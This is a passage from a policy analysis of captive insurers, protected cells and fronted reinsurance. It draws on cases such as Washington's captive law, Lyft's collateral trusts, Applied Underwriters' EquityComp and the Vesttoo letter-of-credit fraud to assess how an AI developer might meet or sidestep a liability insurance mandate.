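Starbucks's first point is hard to fault as a description of who bears the loss, but it fits poorly with a benefit of captives that Chansky and colleagues list. A captive can issue a certificate of insurance when a customer or regulator demands one, which a company that keeps its own risk cannot do. An AI developer could therefore show its captive's certificate to the agency enforcing an insurance mandate, and tell the tax office that it was only insuring itself. Anyone drafting a mandate would have to specify whether a captive's coverage counts as insurance or as self-insurance.

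In March 2020, at the legislature's request, Kreidler's office suspended its enforcement so that the state could study captives first.

### What the state found when it looked

Washington did not know how many local companies had captives, so Milliman surveyed 5,015 companies with revenue of at least $10 million. At first 341 said they used a captive, but 124 did not answer the follow-up questions. Of the other 217, only 47 confirmed that they had used one in the previous ten years. A few large captive owners never replied, despite repeated requests.

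From the survey, Milliman estimated that Washington companies paid their captives $900 million in 2018 and $300 million in 2019. Four large owners accounted for about 99% of the drop among the companies that answered. In *Washington Captive Premiums Plummet in Response to Enforcement Actions*, Cutcher (2021) linked the fall to Kreidler's campaign. Chansky and colleagues were more cautious because they had not asked the four owners for their reasons.

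The tax is a believable reason, though. A captive with more than $25 million in premiums typically spends 1% of them or less on running costs and saves its owner about 2.5% in federal tax. A 2% state tax would take most of that saving. Owners could also cancel their captives' cover with little harm, because they were bearing the losses anyway. Milliman found that at least 85% of the premium went on policies that reimburse the parent or its affiliates, and that most captive insurance is optional.

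An AI developer under a mandate could not cancel its cover, but it could change how or where it bought that cover. Washington's experience suggests that a 2% charge might be enough to make a developer try to do so.

The reimbursement policies raise a separate problem for a mandate. Like reinsurance that only repays claims already paid, they may pay nothing once the policyholder is bankrupt. Most of the captive insurance in Washington worked this way without hurting anyone, because the only claimants were the parent companies and their affiliates. A policy meant to protect the public would need different wording.

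### Washington's 2021 law

The Washington Senate passed a bill on captives by 49 votes to 0, and it became law in May 2021. *Senate Bill Report 2SSB 5315* (2021) lists a representative of Amazon and Starbucks among the bill's supporters. Supporters argued that captive insurance should be permitted because it is similar to self-insurance. Starbucks had made the same comparison earlier, against the commissioner.

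Under the Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 48.201 RCW Captive Insurance*, a captive may insure its owner directly if at least one of the companies it covers has its main place of business in Washington. The captive must also register, pay a $2,500 fee and be in good standing in its domicile. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by at least $1 million, and audited accounts must show that it can pay its debts as they fall due. It pays a 2% tax on premiums for Washington risks.

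The law settled the argument about location largely in the companies' favour. A risk now counts as a Washington risk if the underlying property or injury is in the state, wherever the parent that the captive reimburses is located. Captives owed back taxes from 2011, but without penalties or interest for the years before the law. On those terms, Starbucks would have owed much less than the nearly $24 million that Kreidler had demanded.

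Kreidler, who had requested the bill, expected it to raise about $2.5 million a year, and supporters told the Senate that back taxes should bring in $29 million. Fines since then have been small. In 2023 the Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner fined a Utah captive, Geoduck Insurance Group, $10,000 for doing business in Washington without registering (*Washington Fines Utah-Domiciled Captive for Failing To Register* (2023)). A Tennessee captive, Maple Shade Assurance, paid $5,000 for the same offence (Captive International's *Washington State fines captive insurer for unregistered business operations* (2025)). The changes in the office's *WSR 26-11-056* (2026) mostly concern filing deadlines and who may audit a captive's accounts.

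The $1 million test gives Washington some say over solvency, but it would do little for victims of an AI catastrophe because it doesn't depend on the size of the policies a captive sells. Liabilities include what a captive already owes, not what it would owe if a disaster happened next year. A captive could therefore issue a $1 billion policy, pass the test with assets only $1 million above its liabilities, and be insolvent the day after an accident. Only the domicile's regulator would be likely to stop it from selling the policy.

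### What a developer's home state could control

Washington is unusual in having tried to control captives. Chansky and colleagues observe that states rarely enforce their insurance laws against captives from elsewhere, and that some, including Ohio and Georgia, tax only the captives they license.

Many states expressly allow a company to buy insurance from an unlicensed insurer if it negotiates the policy mainly outside the state, reports the purchase and pays a tax. This is called independent procurement. California taxed the premiums at 3% at the time of the Milliman study. At that rate, if a developer headquartered in California paid its Arizona captive $50 million for a $1 billion policy, California could collect $1.5 million. The captive would not need a California licence, so California would not routinely supervise its capital.

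The developer's home state may also have trouble getting information about the captive. Arizona requires a captive to keep its books in Arizona and to have a manager there. The home state's regulator can ask for documents, but the domicile's regulator approves changes to the captive's business plan, including its reinsurance. If the captive lent most of its money to its parent, the home state might find out only from the next accounts.

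A 2010 federal law could further narrow the role of other states. It allows only the insured company's home state, generally the one where it has its headquarters, to regulate or tax insurance bought from an unlicensed insurer. It is unclear whether the law covers captives. If it does, a state where an AI developer's victims live could not regulate or tax the purchase unless it was also the developer's home state.

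A legislature could still write capital requirements into an AI insurance mandate. But if the mandate accepted any captive in good standing in its domicile, as Washington's registration law largely does, a state chosen by the developer would mostly decide how much capital the captive must hold.

### Life insurers' captives and PHL Variable

No one disputed Cypress's capital, so the case cannot show whether owners use captives to hold less capital. Life insurance offers more direct evidence, because life insurers make long-term promises to the public and regulators tell them how much to set aside.

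Suppose a life insurer's state requires it to hold $1 billion against its policies. The insurer reinsures the policies with a captive under the same ownership, in a domicile that accepts $700 million in investments and a $300 million guarantee from the owner. If the insurer's own regulator gives full credit for the reinsurance, the insurer can treat the $1 billion as covered. The group can then spend $300 million on something else, but it still owes its policyholders the same amount.

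PHL Variable Insurance, a life insurer under Connecticut's supervision, shows that such arrangements can fail. Nassau Financial Group, a subsidiary of the private equity firm Golden Gate Capital, bought PHL in 2016, and PHL now has a capital shortfall of $2.2 billion. State authorities said that PHL's investments under Nassau did worse than expected and that its deals with captive reinsurers did not protect enough capital, according to Claims Journal's *Golden Gate Sued Over Insurer's $2.2 Billion Capital Shortfall* (2026).

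Connecticut regulators tried to rehabilitate PHL but have dropped that plan, and the company is heading for liquidation. A moratorium capped benefits at $250,000 or $300,000, depending on the policy, so a family expecting $1 million from a life policy could receive less than a third of that.

Policyholders sued Golden Gate in September 2026, alleging that it and Nassau moved more than $2 billion through captive reinsurance, some of it offshore, and used the deals to hide PHL's problems. Nassau says the claims have no merit, and no court has ruled on them. PHL was also in trouble before Nassau bought it, so captives were at most one cause of its failure. We can't tell from one failed company how much capital captives usually save their owners.

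The comparison with an AI developer is imperfect. A developer with tens of billions in cash could rescue an underfunded captive, as long as the accident had not ruined the developer too. Life insurance claims are also much easier to predict than AI catastrophes, so it is easier to calculate how much money a life insurer needs. A life insurer's shortfall is also likely to show up as policyholders die or cash in their policies, while a captive that covers only rare disasters could be underfunded for decades before anyone made a claim.

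PHL had more protection than a developer's captive would in one respect, because it was an ordinary licensed insurer and its own state could supervise its solvency directly. The captives reinsured it, and they still left it without enough capital. If a developer's captive sold the policy itself, there would be no such insurer between the captive and victims, and the only regulator with full authority over the captive's capital would be the one the developer had picked.

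## Ride-hailing and driverless cars: a captive behind a licensed insurer

Uber and Lyft both own captives. The law requires cover for the people their drivers injure, and a captive usually cannot provide it alone, so a licensed insurer issues the policy and the captive reinsures part of it. By comparison, California already requires manufacturers of driverless cars to prove that they can pay for crashes, but lets them do so without an insurer.

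### What ride-hailing laws require

US states commonly require $1 million of liability cover while a ride-hailing driver is carrying a passenger or on the way to collect one. Many accept a policy from a licensed insurer or an eligible surplus lines insurer, which is an unlicensed insurer that the state allows brokers to use. A captive licensed only in another state normally doesn't qualify as either.

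Lyft reports in its *Annual Report 2025* that it buys policies from outside insurers to meet these rules, but that it often bears "substantial financial risk" for car accidents through its captive and through deductibles. Under a deductible, the insurer can pay a victim and then bill Lyft for the first part of the loss, so Lyft could keep much of the risk even without a captive.

### How Lyft and Uber keep the risk

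In nearly all US states, Lyft's captive, Pacific Valley Insurance Company, reinsures "a portion" of the car-accident risk for some of the insurers that issue Lyft's policies. Lyft says the portion may change.

The insurers' contracts require the reinsurance premiums to go into trust accounts at an outside financial institution, so the insurers do not rely solely on the captive's promise to pay. When an insurer pays a claim that the captive has reinsured, it takes the captive's share from the trust.

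At the end of 2025, these trusts held $1.9 billion. That was equal to nearly nine-tenths of Lyft's insurance reserves, the $2.2 billion it estimated it would have to pay for accidents that had already happened. The trusts may cover a smaller share of everything Lyft owes, because it separately lists $893 million of other insurance-related liabilities.

This collateral is also good quality. More than 90% of Lyft's restricted investments are US government securities or commercial paper (short-term company debt), which should keep most of their value if Lyft goes bankrupt. Rent-A-Center's captive, by contrast, held shares in its own parent.

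Lyft's reserves were $1.3 billion at the end of 2023 and have grown by about 63% in the two years since. Lyft attributes the recent growth to more rides and higher commercial car insurance rates. In 2024 it also cited its decision to keep more risk in some markets. Outside insurers had been raising premiums and deductibles, so cost was probably a large part of the reason for that decision.

Uber appears to have a similar arrangement on a larger scale. It uses outside insurers, self-insurance and a wholly owned captive to cover car accidents, general liability and injuries to workers. Its insurance reserves rose from $9.8 billion at the end of 2024 to about $12.5 billion at the end of 2025, though the captive may not hold all of them. Uber also had about $11.4 billion in restricted cash and investments, most of which probably backs insurance claims.

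### How much risk one reinsurance deal moved

In February 2025 Lyft's captive bought reinsurance from Riverstone, an unrelated company, for policies written between October 2020 and September 2022. Riverstone agreed to cover up to $120.5 million of claims for a premium of $85.1 million.

The most Riverstone could lose on claims is the difference, about $35 million. Lyft also paid it $8.4 million in interest, which reduces the maximum loss to about $27 million. If the claims cost more than $120.5 million, the captive again pays the excess.

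The captive kept most of the premium and uses it to pay claims on Riverstone's behalf. This protects the captive if Riverstone fails.

The deal transferred some risk, but it could not have made those rides safer because the policies dated from 2020 to 2022 and the crashes had already happened. Riverstone had good reason to study how much the remaining claims would cost, but none to study how Lyft chose its drivers in 2025. An AI developer's captive could buy the same kind of cover for old claims, and a regulator who saw only that it had bought reinsurance might think an outsider was watching the developer's current models.

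### A $1 million claim

Suppose a ride-hailing driver with a passenger on board runs a red light and hits a cyclist. A court awards the cyclist $1 million. A licensed insurer has issued a $1 million policy and reinsured 80% of it with the company's captive. (The 80% is invented for the example.)

The insurer pays the cyclist $1 million. It then tries to recover $800,000 from the trust, or from the captive if the trust doesn't have enough. Under the table's assumptions, a bankrupt company's captive is also insolvent and pays its creditors ten cents on the dollar.

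| Situation | Cyclist receives | Insurer recovers | Insurer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company solvent | $1 million | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Company bankrupt, trust holds all that the captive owes | $1 million | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Company bankrupt, trust holds half | $1 million | $440,000 | $560,000 |
| Company bankrupt, no trust | $1 million | $80,000 | $920,000 |

In the third row, the insurer takes $400,000 from the trust and claims the other $400,000 from the captive, which pays $40,000. In practice, one trust backs thousands of claims, so the insurer might recover the full amount of the earliest claims and very little of later ones.

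The cyclist receives the same amount in every row, which is the main advantage of fronting.

The protection stops at the policy limit. Lyft reports that some claims have exceeded its cover and that it has paid part of the excess. The cyclist also needs the licensed insurer to stay solvent, and Lyft warns investors that its insurers might become insolvent.

### What the licensed insurer has reason to check

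The insurer has two reasons to care how a ride-hailing company operates. It pays its own share of every claim, and it may have to pay the captive's share if the captive cannot.

Suppose one company's drivers cause $500 million of insured claims a year, and better screening would cut that by 10%, or $50 million. An insurer that kept all the risk would save the full $50 million, at least until it next adjusted its prices. One that kept 20% of the risk would save $10 million, so it would still have some reason to ask about screening. One that passed all the risk to the captive and held full collateral would save nothing. It would earn a fee for issuing the policy, which safer driving would not increase.

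The captive's owner gets the rest of the saving, which gives a ride-hailing company a strong reason to prevent crashes. Lyft set aside $975 million for accidents that happened in 2025, or about a dollar for every ride. Managers can see a cost like that in each year's accounts and check whether a new safety measure reduces it.

Insurers that rely on collateral have most reason to check whether there is enough of it. If a trust holds $2 billion and the claims eventually cost $2.4 billion, the insurers could lose $400 million in a bankruptcy. Underestimating claims like this is plausible, because Lyft has sometimes had to increase its reserves for accidents from earlier years.

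An independent actuarial firm periodically reviews Lyft's reserves, and Uber's auditor prepares its own estimates for part of Uber's reserves. These outsiders estimate what crashes will cost, but they have no duty to make drivers safer. The arrangement also assumes that the collateral is genuine, unlike the forged bank guarantees in the Vesttoo case.

### Why this would be harder for AI developers

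If each of Lyft's 945 million rides in 2025 had carried $1 million of cover, the policy limits would have totaled about $945 trillion. Its insurers accept less than $2 billion in trust as collateral, because only a tiny share of rides end in a serious crash and one crash rarely causes another. Collateral based on expected claims will usually be close to what the insurers need.

A trust that held only the premium would fall far short of the losses from an AI catastrophe. Suppose a developer's captive reinsured all of a $1 billion policy and, as with Lyft, put only its $50 million premium into a trust. If a $1 billion disaster happened in the first year, the licensed insurer would have to try to recover the other $950 million from a captive that might have nothing left.

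A sensible insurer would therefore ask for much more collateral, perhaps the full $1 billion. Anthropic could provide that, but a start-up could not. Full collateral would also remove most of the insurer's reason to examine the developer's models. If the developer offered less, the insurer might refuse to issue the policy.

A ride-hailing company also has thousands of small crashes a year to show it whether its precautions work. An AI developer that has never caused a catastrophe has no such record, so it would learn much less from keeping its risk in a captive.

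### California's $5 million rule for driverless cars

For years, the California Code of Regulations has required manufacturers to show that they can pay $5 million in court judgments for deaths, injuries and property damage before they test driverless cars on public roads. A California Legislature bill specifies the same amount for manufacturers that want to put the cars into service.

The manufacturer can meet the requirement in three ways.

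The California Code of Regulations' section *Instrument of Insurance* requires the policy to come from a licensed insurer or an eligible surplus lines insurer. A captive licensed only in Vermont or Arizona would not normally qualify, but it could reinsure a qualifying insurer, as Lyft's captive does.

A surety bond is a promise by one company, the surety, to pay if another fails to. The California Code of Regulations' section *Surety Bond* sets the bond at $5 million. A surety normally has the right to recover what it pays from the manufacturer, so its position is much like that of a licensed insurer that has passed all its risk to a captive. It loses money only if the manufacturer cannot repay it, so it has more reason to study the manufacturer's finances than its software.

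The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can give the manufacturer a certificate of self-insurance, which allows it to rely on its own money. A manufacturer with this certificate needs no insurer, captive or otherwise, to satisfy this rule.

### How demanding the self-insurance test is

Under the California Code of Regulations' section *Certificate of Self-Insurance*, as it stood in March 2024, the manufacturer must submit audited accounts showing a net worth of at least $5 million for the previous three years and must have no unpaid final judgments from a vehicle collision. The DMV can demand more evidence if it later receives information suggesting that the manufacturer no longer qualifies, and it can cancel the certificate on certain grounds.

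Net worth is what a company owns minus what it owes, and little of it may be cash. Suppose a start-up has $4 million of test cars and computers, $1 million in the bank, and no debts. Its net worth is $5 million, so it could pass. If one of its cars then causes a crash and a court awards the victims $5 million, the start-up can pay $1 million at once. The victims would have to wait for the rest while it sold its equipment, probably for much less than $4 million.

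If the start-up had bought insurance or a bond, the victims could have collected the full $5 million. The DMV could withdraw the certificate once it learned of the unpaid judgment, but that would protect only people the start-up might injure later.

The testing rules also do not allow a cash deposit in place of a bond. This is a little odd, because $5 million held by the state would protect victims better than $5 million of net worth.

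The three-year requirement keeps out new companies, and the audit makes it harder to invent assets. For a large manufacturer, the certificate probably ensures that victims of an ordinary crash are paid. Its weakness is that the required net worth is $5 million whether a company has 10 cars or 10,000.

California's $5 million minimum is also small for a single severe crash. A Florida jury awarded more than $240 million over a fatal Tesla Autopilot crash, about 48 times that minimum. The rule refers to "a judgment or judgments" in the amount of $5 million, which suggests that the minimum covers all accidents together, not each one separately.

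None of the sources cited here shows whether Waymo or Tesla uses insurance, a bond or self-insurance to meet the requirement. Tesla could easily pass the net-worth test, and Waymo almost certainly could too. Either might still buy insurance, for example to have an insurer handle its claims.

### What changed in 2026

On April 28, 2026, the DMV approved a broad revision of its driverless-vehicle rules that opened the state to heavier driverless vehicles for freight and public transport (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). The final rules still accept insurance, self-insurance or a bond, as the law firm Covington confirms in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Two earlier drafts, California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.8* (2025) and its *Second Modified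 Regulatory Text Article 3.8*, also included the self-insurance option, and both apply the conditions for testing to cars in commercial service.

The $5 million minimum looks even smaller for heavy trucks, because a loaded truck can do far more damage than a car. A statute sets the amount, so the DMV could not have raised it for trucks on its own.

The new rules focus much more on safety than on money. Manufacturers need separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial service, and must complete a minimum number of miles for each. Covington reports that they must now also submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The California Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have promised to challenge the rules in court.

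California's DMV therefore judges for itself whether a driverless car is safe rather than depending on an insurer, and the $5 million requirement only has to provide some money for victims. Self-insurance does less harm under this system than it would under Weil's proposal, in which the insurer's safety judgment replaces the government's.

A law for AI developers that copied California's self-insurance option would make captives almost irrelevant. Even if the required amount were $1 billion, a developer as rich as Anthropic could probably qualify to self-insure by submitting its accounts. But accounts submitted before a disaster would not guarantee that the developer could pay victims afterwards.

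## Protected cells: the Applied Underwriters and Vesttoo cases

Lyft and Uber own the captives that reinsure their licensed insurers. A company can get a similar result without owning an insurer by renting a protected cell, which is a compartment of an insurer that someone else owns. Applied Underwriters, a US insurance group then owned by Berkshire Hathaway, used cells to pass the cost of workplace injuries back to employers that had bought ordinary insurance. In the Vesttoo case, insurers relied on reinsurance secured by bank guarantees that turned out to be forged.

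### Who owns a cell and what its creditors can reach

Under Vermont law, a sponsor sets up the cell company and provides at least part of its capital, and each business that rents a cell is called a participant. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *§ 6032. Definitions*, a cell is normally an account on the company's books, though the state's insurance commissioner can allow it to be a separate legal entity.

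The Vermont General Assembly's *§ 6036. Participants in sponsored captive insurance companies* (2017) does not require a participant to own shares in the cell company. An AI developer could therefore insure itself through a cell and truthfully report that it owned no insurer.

A cell may also need very little capital. Vermont law requires only $100,000 for a whole cell company, compared with $250,000 for a pure captive, and its section on minimum capital gives no separate figure for a cell. The commissioner can require more capital and must approve each participant's contract before it takes effect.

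The Vermont General Assembly's *§ 6034. Protected cells* requires the company to keep separate accounts for each cell and bars it from using one cell's assets to pay for its other insurance business. The company also needs the commissioner's approval to transfer assets from a cell to the sponsor or the participant, and the commissioner must refuse if the transfer would make the cell insolvent. That rule would probably cover a loan-back, so a Vermont cell may protect its cash better than some captives do.

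Suppose a cell has issued a $1 billion policy but holds only $60 million. The company's other cells hold $500 million, and its general account, which belongs to no cell, holds $2 million. If a $1 billion claim arrives, the participant's contract lets it collect only its share of the cell's assets, so the policy is worth at most $60 million. The Vermont General Assembly's *§ 6039. Claimant recourse* bars the cell's creditors from claiming the $500 million or the $2 million.

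Under the Vermont General Assembly's *§ 6038. Delinquency of sponsored captive insurance companies*, money from the general account can help a cell only if the sponsor agrees and the commissioner approves. If a cell cannot pay its claims, the company must tell the commissioner within 10 business days. The commissioner can then detach the insolvent cell, or rescue the solvent ones by turning them into separate captives. These steps protect the other participants but provide no more money for the victims.

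A pure captive, like a cell, can't pay more than it has. But a cell's policy might look safer than it is, because the cell belongs to a company with far more assets than victims could reach. The law gives the commissioner discretion to address this by requiring a licensed insurer to front the policy, or by requiring reinsurance or collateral.

### Whether a cell can be sued

In 2010 Pacific Re, a Montana cell company, set up "Cell 5" for Safebuilt Insurance Services, an agency that arranged policies on behalf of insurers. The cell reinsured a company in the AmTrust insurance group. When AmTrust demanded arbitration in 2014, Pacific Re argued that the dispute concerned only the cell.

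In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana rejected that argument. Under Montana law, an unincorporated cell is not a legal person separate from its company, so it cannot sue or be sued on its own. Pacific Re had signed the contract for the cell and had to take part in the arbitration. The judge left the arbitrators free to consider the separation of assets, so the ruling did not settle whose money would pay the claim.

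The credit rating firm Fitch worried that the ruling tied cells too closely to the company they belong to, so that the company's failure might disrupt healthy cells. Nigel Feetham, a lawyer who has written a book on cell companies, replied that many jurisdictions had already changed their laws to prevent this (Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Montana ruling is not detrimental to PCCs globally, says Hassans*).

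AmTrust won the arbitration against both Pacific Re and the cell, then pursued Safebuilt for the money. In *AmTrust North America, Inc. et al v. Safebuilt Insurance Services, Inc* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered Safebuilt to pay about $7.8 million. Most of the money went into a trust account as collateral for claims. Safebuilt was liable because its participation agreement obliged it to fund the cell's liabilities, according to HarrisMartin's *General Agent Ordered to Pay $7.8 Million to Satisfy Reinsurance Arbitration Award* (2016). Safebuilt dropped its appeal three months later (HarrisMartin's *Safebuilt Drops Appeal of $7.8 Million Ruling* (2017)).

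Under a clause like Safebuilt's, the business that rents the cell bears the whole loss. Without one, the business can lose only what it has put into the cell, and if the loss is larger, somebody else goes unpaid.

### How Applied Underwriters' contracts fitted together

State laws require most employers to insure their workers against injury. An employer with a "guaranteed cost" policy pays a premium that does not depend on that year's injuries. A $300,000 premium stays the same whether injuries cost $50,000 or $900,000. Under a "retrospective" plan, the employer pays a deposit, and the insurer later recalculates the premium from the actual losses. The employer might pay $150,000 after a good year and $800,000 after a bad one.

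In many states, small and medium-sized employers may buy only guaranteed cost policies. Applied Underwriters' EquityComp program gave them a guaranteed cost policy and made them pay as if they had a retrospective plan. Chief Judge Gregory (2019), in *Minnieland Private Day Sch., Inc. v. Applied Underwriters Captive Risk Assurance Co*, set out the contracts for a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit. Minnieland, which runs schools and childcare in Virginia, joined in January 2013:

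1. Minnieland asked Applied Underwriters to have its companies issue workers' compensation policies. They would do so only if Minnieland also signed a "reinsurance participation agreement".
2. Minnieland signed that agreement the same day. It ran for three years, and the other party was Applied Underwriters Captive Risk Assurance Company (AUCRA).
3. The next day, another company in the group, Continental Indemnity, insured Minnieland under the first of three one-year guaranteed cost policies.
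4. Continental shared its risk with other insurers in the group, and AUCRA reinsured a layer of it.
5. Part of what Minnieland paid went into a cell, which funded AUCRA's share of the losses. Minnieland could get money back if its workers had few injuries, but had to pay more if they had many.

AUCRA was the insurance group's captive. Minnieland owned no part of it and only had a cell there. But the participation agreement "actually controls what the insured pays", according to *Is Your Workers Compensation Program Unlawful?* by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. An injured worker would still claim under Continental's policy.

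### What the employers had to pay

Minnieland paid an average of $58,810 a month for 33 months, or about $1.94 million in total, almost exactly the estimated premiums on all three of its policies. AUCRA then charged $471,213 for November 2015, eight times the average, and $414,604 for December. Together the two bills would have raised Minnieland's total cost by about 46%.

AUCRA refused to explain either bill. Minnieland paid the first but not the second, and on December 16 it received notice that both the participation agreement and its insurance would end on December 27. Workers hurt before that date still had a claim against Continental, but the dispute put their future protection at risk because Minnieland had 11 days to replace cover that the law required.

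Shasta Linen, a family-owned linen rental business in California, had a similar experience. It first bought a guaranteed cost policy from California Insurance Company, another Applied Underwriters company, and then joined EquityComp. When it decided not to renew, it received a bill for nearly $250,000, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Berkshire Hathaway insurer circumvents regulatory review at expense of California businesses* (2016). The participation agreement could keep it paying for seven years, though the program lasted three.

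Leaving EquityComp early could be very expensive. The department calculated that a business with a $300,000 premium would owe $114,000 if it cancelled a guaranteed cost policy after 100 days, but more than $1.1 million if it cancelled EquityComp at the same point.

Shasta Linen also had little chance to foresee this. It received the participation agreement only after the program had started, and the agreement left out parts of the formulas for calculating its bills, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Berkshire Hathaway subsidiary’s bait and switch marketing tactics halted by regulator agreement* (2017).

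The program was very profitable. California Insurance Company made $47 million in the three years before it introduced EquityComp (about $16 million a year) and $220 million in the four years after ($55 million a year). Its net loss ratio fell from 77.7% to between 19% and 30%, while the industry average was over 80%. That fall does not measure how much risk went back to employers, because a net ratio normally excludes losses that an insurer has passed to reinsurers such as AUCRA.

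### The Shasta Linen ruling and what followed

In June 2016 California's insurance commissioner, Dave Jones, ruled for Shasta Linen. The participation agreement had changed the terms of the policy, so it was void because the companies had not filed it with the state. Jones freed Shasta Linen from the extra payments and ordered California Insurance Company to repay anything it had collected above the guaranteed cost premium. In effect, the ruling moved Shasta Linen's risk back to the insurer.

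Jones also found that Applied Underwriters had said in a patent application that one aim of the program was to get around regulators. The agreement sent disputes to arbitration in the British Virgin Islands under Nebraska law.

Applied Underwriters called the decision "factually and legally deficient" in its *EquityComp California Facts Sheet* (2017). But in September 2016, under the California Department of Insurance's *Stipulated Consent Cease and Desist Order*, the companies had agreed not to issue or renew such agreements in California unless they first filed them and the state did not object. They did not admit the allegations. The department rejected the version they filed that year, according to Workers' Comp Executive's *Applied Underwriters' Continuing Saga*.

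In October 2016 a federal court declined to follow Jones's ruling, holding that he had misinterpreted the filing law (JD Supra). The companies and the department settled in June 2017. The companies dropped their court challenge to Jones's ruling, which remains a precedent for the department. They could sell a revised program with lower rates and better disclosure, but only to businesses able to absorb the risk. Jones said the department had no authority to go further, because California had partly deregulated this kind of insurance in the 1990s.

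Shasta Linen and two other employers also sued in federal court. The judge threw out their racketeering claims but let their unfair competition claims continue (Cain, in *Mixed Ruling In Applied Underwriters Class Action*). In April 2019 he again refused to let them represent other employers in a class action (HarrisMartin's *Calif. Judge Denies Renewed Motion for Class Certification in Applied Underwriters Case* (2019)).

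Regulators in other states reached conclusions similar to Jones's. Vermont barred Applied Underwriters from selling the participation agreement alongside guaranteed cost policies, and in Wisconsin its companies agreed to stop selling EquityComp and similar programs.

In Minnieland's case, AUCRA argued that the participation agreement was separate from the insurance. Gregory disagreed, because Minnieland could not have had the policies without signing the agreement, and the agreement's formulas made no sense without the policies' premiums. The court therefore read the agreement and the policies as a single insurance contract. Virginia does not allow arbitration clauses in insurance contracts, so Minnieland could take its claims to court.

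None of these decisions held that an employer may not bear the cost of its workers' injuries. Bearing that cost can make an employer more careful, as it does a ride-hailing company, but EquityComp's hidden formula weakened that incentive. Minnieland could hardly judge whether a safety measure was worth buying without knowing how much an injury would add to its bill.

### Vesttoo's forged letters of credit

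Vesttoo ran an online platform where investors could back reinsurance. They had to provide standby letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the investor cannot.

Suppose an insurer buys $100 million of reinsurance this way and then has $60 million of claims to pass on. If the investor fails to pay, the insurer presents the letter to the bank and collects $60 million. If the letter is a forgery, the bank owes nothing, but the insurer must still pay its policyholders.

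The fraud came to light in 2023, and Vesttoo went bankrupt. Forgers had created almost $3.36 billion of letters of credit, at least $2.81 billion of them linked to China Construction Bank, according to the trade publication Artemis (*China Construction Bank manager accused of accepting bribes from Vesttoo employee*). The main investor behind those letters was Yu Po Holdings, which many in the industry suspect was only a shell company.

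Lam Chun-yin was a relationship manager at a retail branch of the bank's Hong Kong subsidiary. He admitted conspiring to take more than $470,000 in cryptocurrency bribes to authenticate false documents guaranteeing over $1.6 billion, according to the ICAC, Hong Kong's anti-corruption agency. On September 18, 2026, a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay the value of the bribes to the bank's subsidiary, not to the insurers that had relied on the letters.

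The agency has applied for warrants to arrest other people. In June 2025 it also accused a former Standard Chartered manager of conspiring to use four more false letters (ICAC). Vesttoo has accused its former chief executive, Yaniv Bertele, and others of fraud (Insurance Insider US's *Vesttoo alleges fraud by ex-CEO, insiders and external parties*). In early 2024 a Tel Aviv court rejected the company's attempt to recover damages from former employees.

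### Who should have checked the letters, and who lost money

The insurers had the strongest reason to check the letters, since they would lose money if the letters were worthless. But a quick check might not have been enough, because Lam wrote to Vesttoo employees from an official bank email address, so an insurer that contacted him would have heard from a real employee of the bank.

But Lam's job was to serve individual customers and had never involved letters of credit. An insurer that found the right department itself, instead of relying on a contact supplied through the deal, would probably have discovered the fraud. The bank's subsidiary eventually uncovered Lam's part in the fraud through an internal investigation.

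Vermont's rule for cells would have helped only partly. If the commissioner requires security and accepts a letter of credit, an approved bank must issue or confirm the letter. China Construction Bank is a real and very large bank, so approving it would not have revealed that it never issued the letters. Confirmation by a second bank would have given much better protection, because the confirming bank also promises to pay and so has a strong reason to check that the letter is genuine.

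The $3.36 billion is the face value of the letters, not the amount anyone lost. An insurer with a worthless $100 million letter and $60 million of claims to pass on is short by $60 million. Even so, some companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Artemis reported little sign in June 2025 that they were closer to recovering much of it. Some lawsuits against China Construction Bank were still in progress.

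### What an AI developer could copy

A developer could use EquityComp's structure to satisfy a mandate for $1 billion of cover. A licensed insurer issues the policy for a $50 million premium, keeps $5 million as a fee and puts $45 million into a cell at an affiliated company. In a separate agreement, the developer promises to pay any losses that the cell cannot. If nothing goes wrong, the developer gets its $45 million back.

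The table shows who would pay a $1 billion claim under this arrangement and some variations. It assumes that a bankrupt developer pays nothing and that the licensed insurer stays solvent.

| Arrangement | Developer solvent | Developer bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Cell alone, with no licensed insurer | Victims get $45 million from the cell and $955 million from the developer | Victims get $45 million |
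| Licensed insurer, with the developer's promise to cover the cell's losses | Victims get $1 billion; the developer bears all of it | Victims get $1 billion; the insurer loses $955 million |
| The same, with a genuine letter of credit for $955 million | Victims get $1 billion; the developer bears all of it | Victims get $1 billion; the bank loses up to $955 million |
| The same, with a forged letter of credit | Victims get $1 billion; the developer bears all of it | Victims get $1 billion; the insurer unexpectedly loses $955 million |

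A loss of $955 million could bankrupt a small insurer, and then the victims would suffer too. An insurer that trusted a forged letter might have sold several such policies, but it could have limited the number if it had known it had no collateral.

A genuine letter would protect the insurer, but the bank, like a surety for a driverless-car company, would mainly examine the developer's finances.

A rule that disqualified only captives owned by AI developers would not prevent this arrangement, because the developer would own neither the insurer nor the cell company. The arrangement would suit a rich developer best, because a start-up could afford to rent a cell but not to back a promise of $955 million.

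Applied Underwriters could collect more money month by month as injuries mounted, but an AI developer might owe the whole $955 million at once. Minnieland also lost its cover at short notice after a dispute over a bill. A dispute over collateral could end an AI developer's cover just as quickly, while models it had already released were still in use.

### What a regulator would need to see

A regulator that saw only the $1 billion policy would miss both kinds of problem. To detect an arrangement like EquityComp, it would need to obtain every contract between the developer and the insurer or the insurer's affiliates, including any promise of a refund or reimbursement, and read them together, as the Fourth Circuit did.

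It could then compare what the developer would pay in a year without a claim and in a year with a $1 billion claim. With ordinary insurance, the developer pays $50 million either way. Under the arrangement above, the developer pays $5 million without a claim and just over $1 billion with one, so it has kept the risk.

If a cell backs the policy, the regulator would need that cell's own accounts, because the company's total assets are a poor guide to what victims could collect. It would also need the participation agreement, to find out whether the developer must contribute more if the cell runs out of money. It should confirm any letter of credit directly with the bank, using contact details that didn't come from the developer or its broker.

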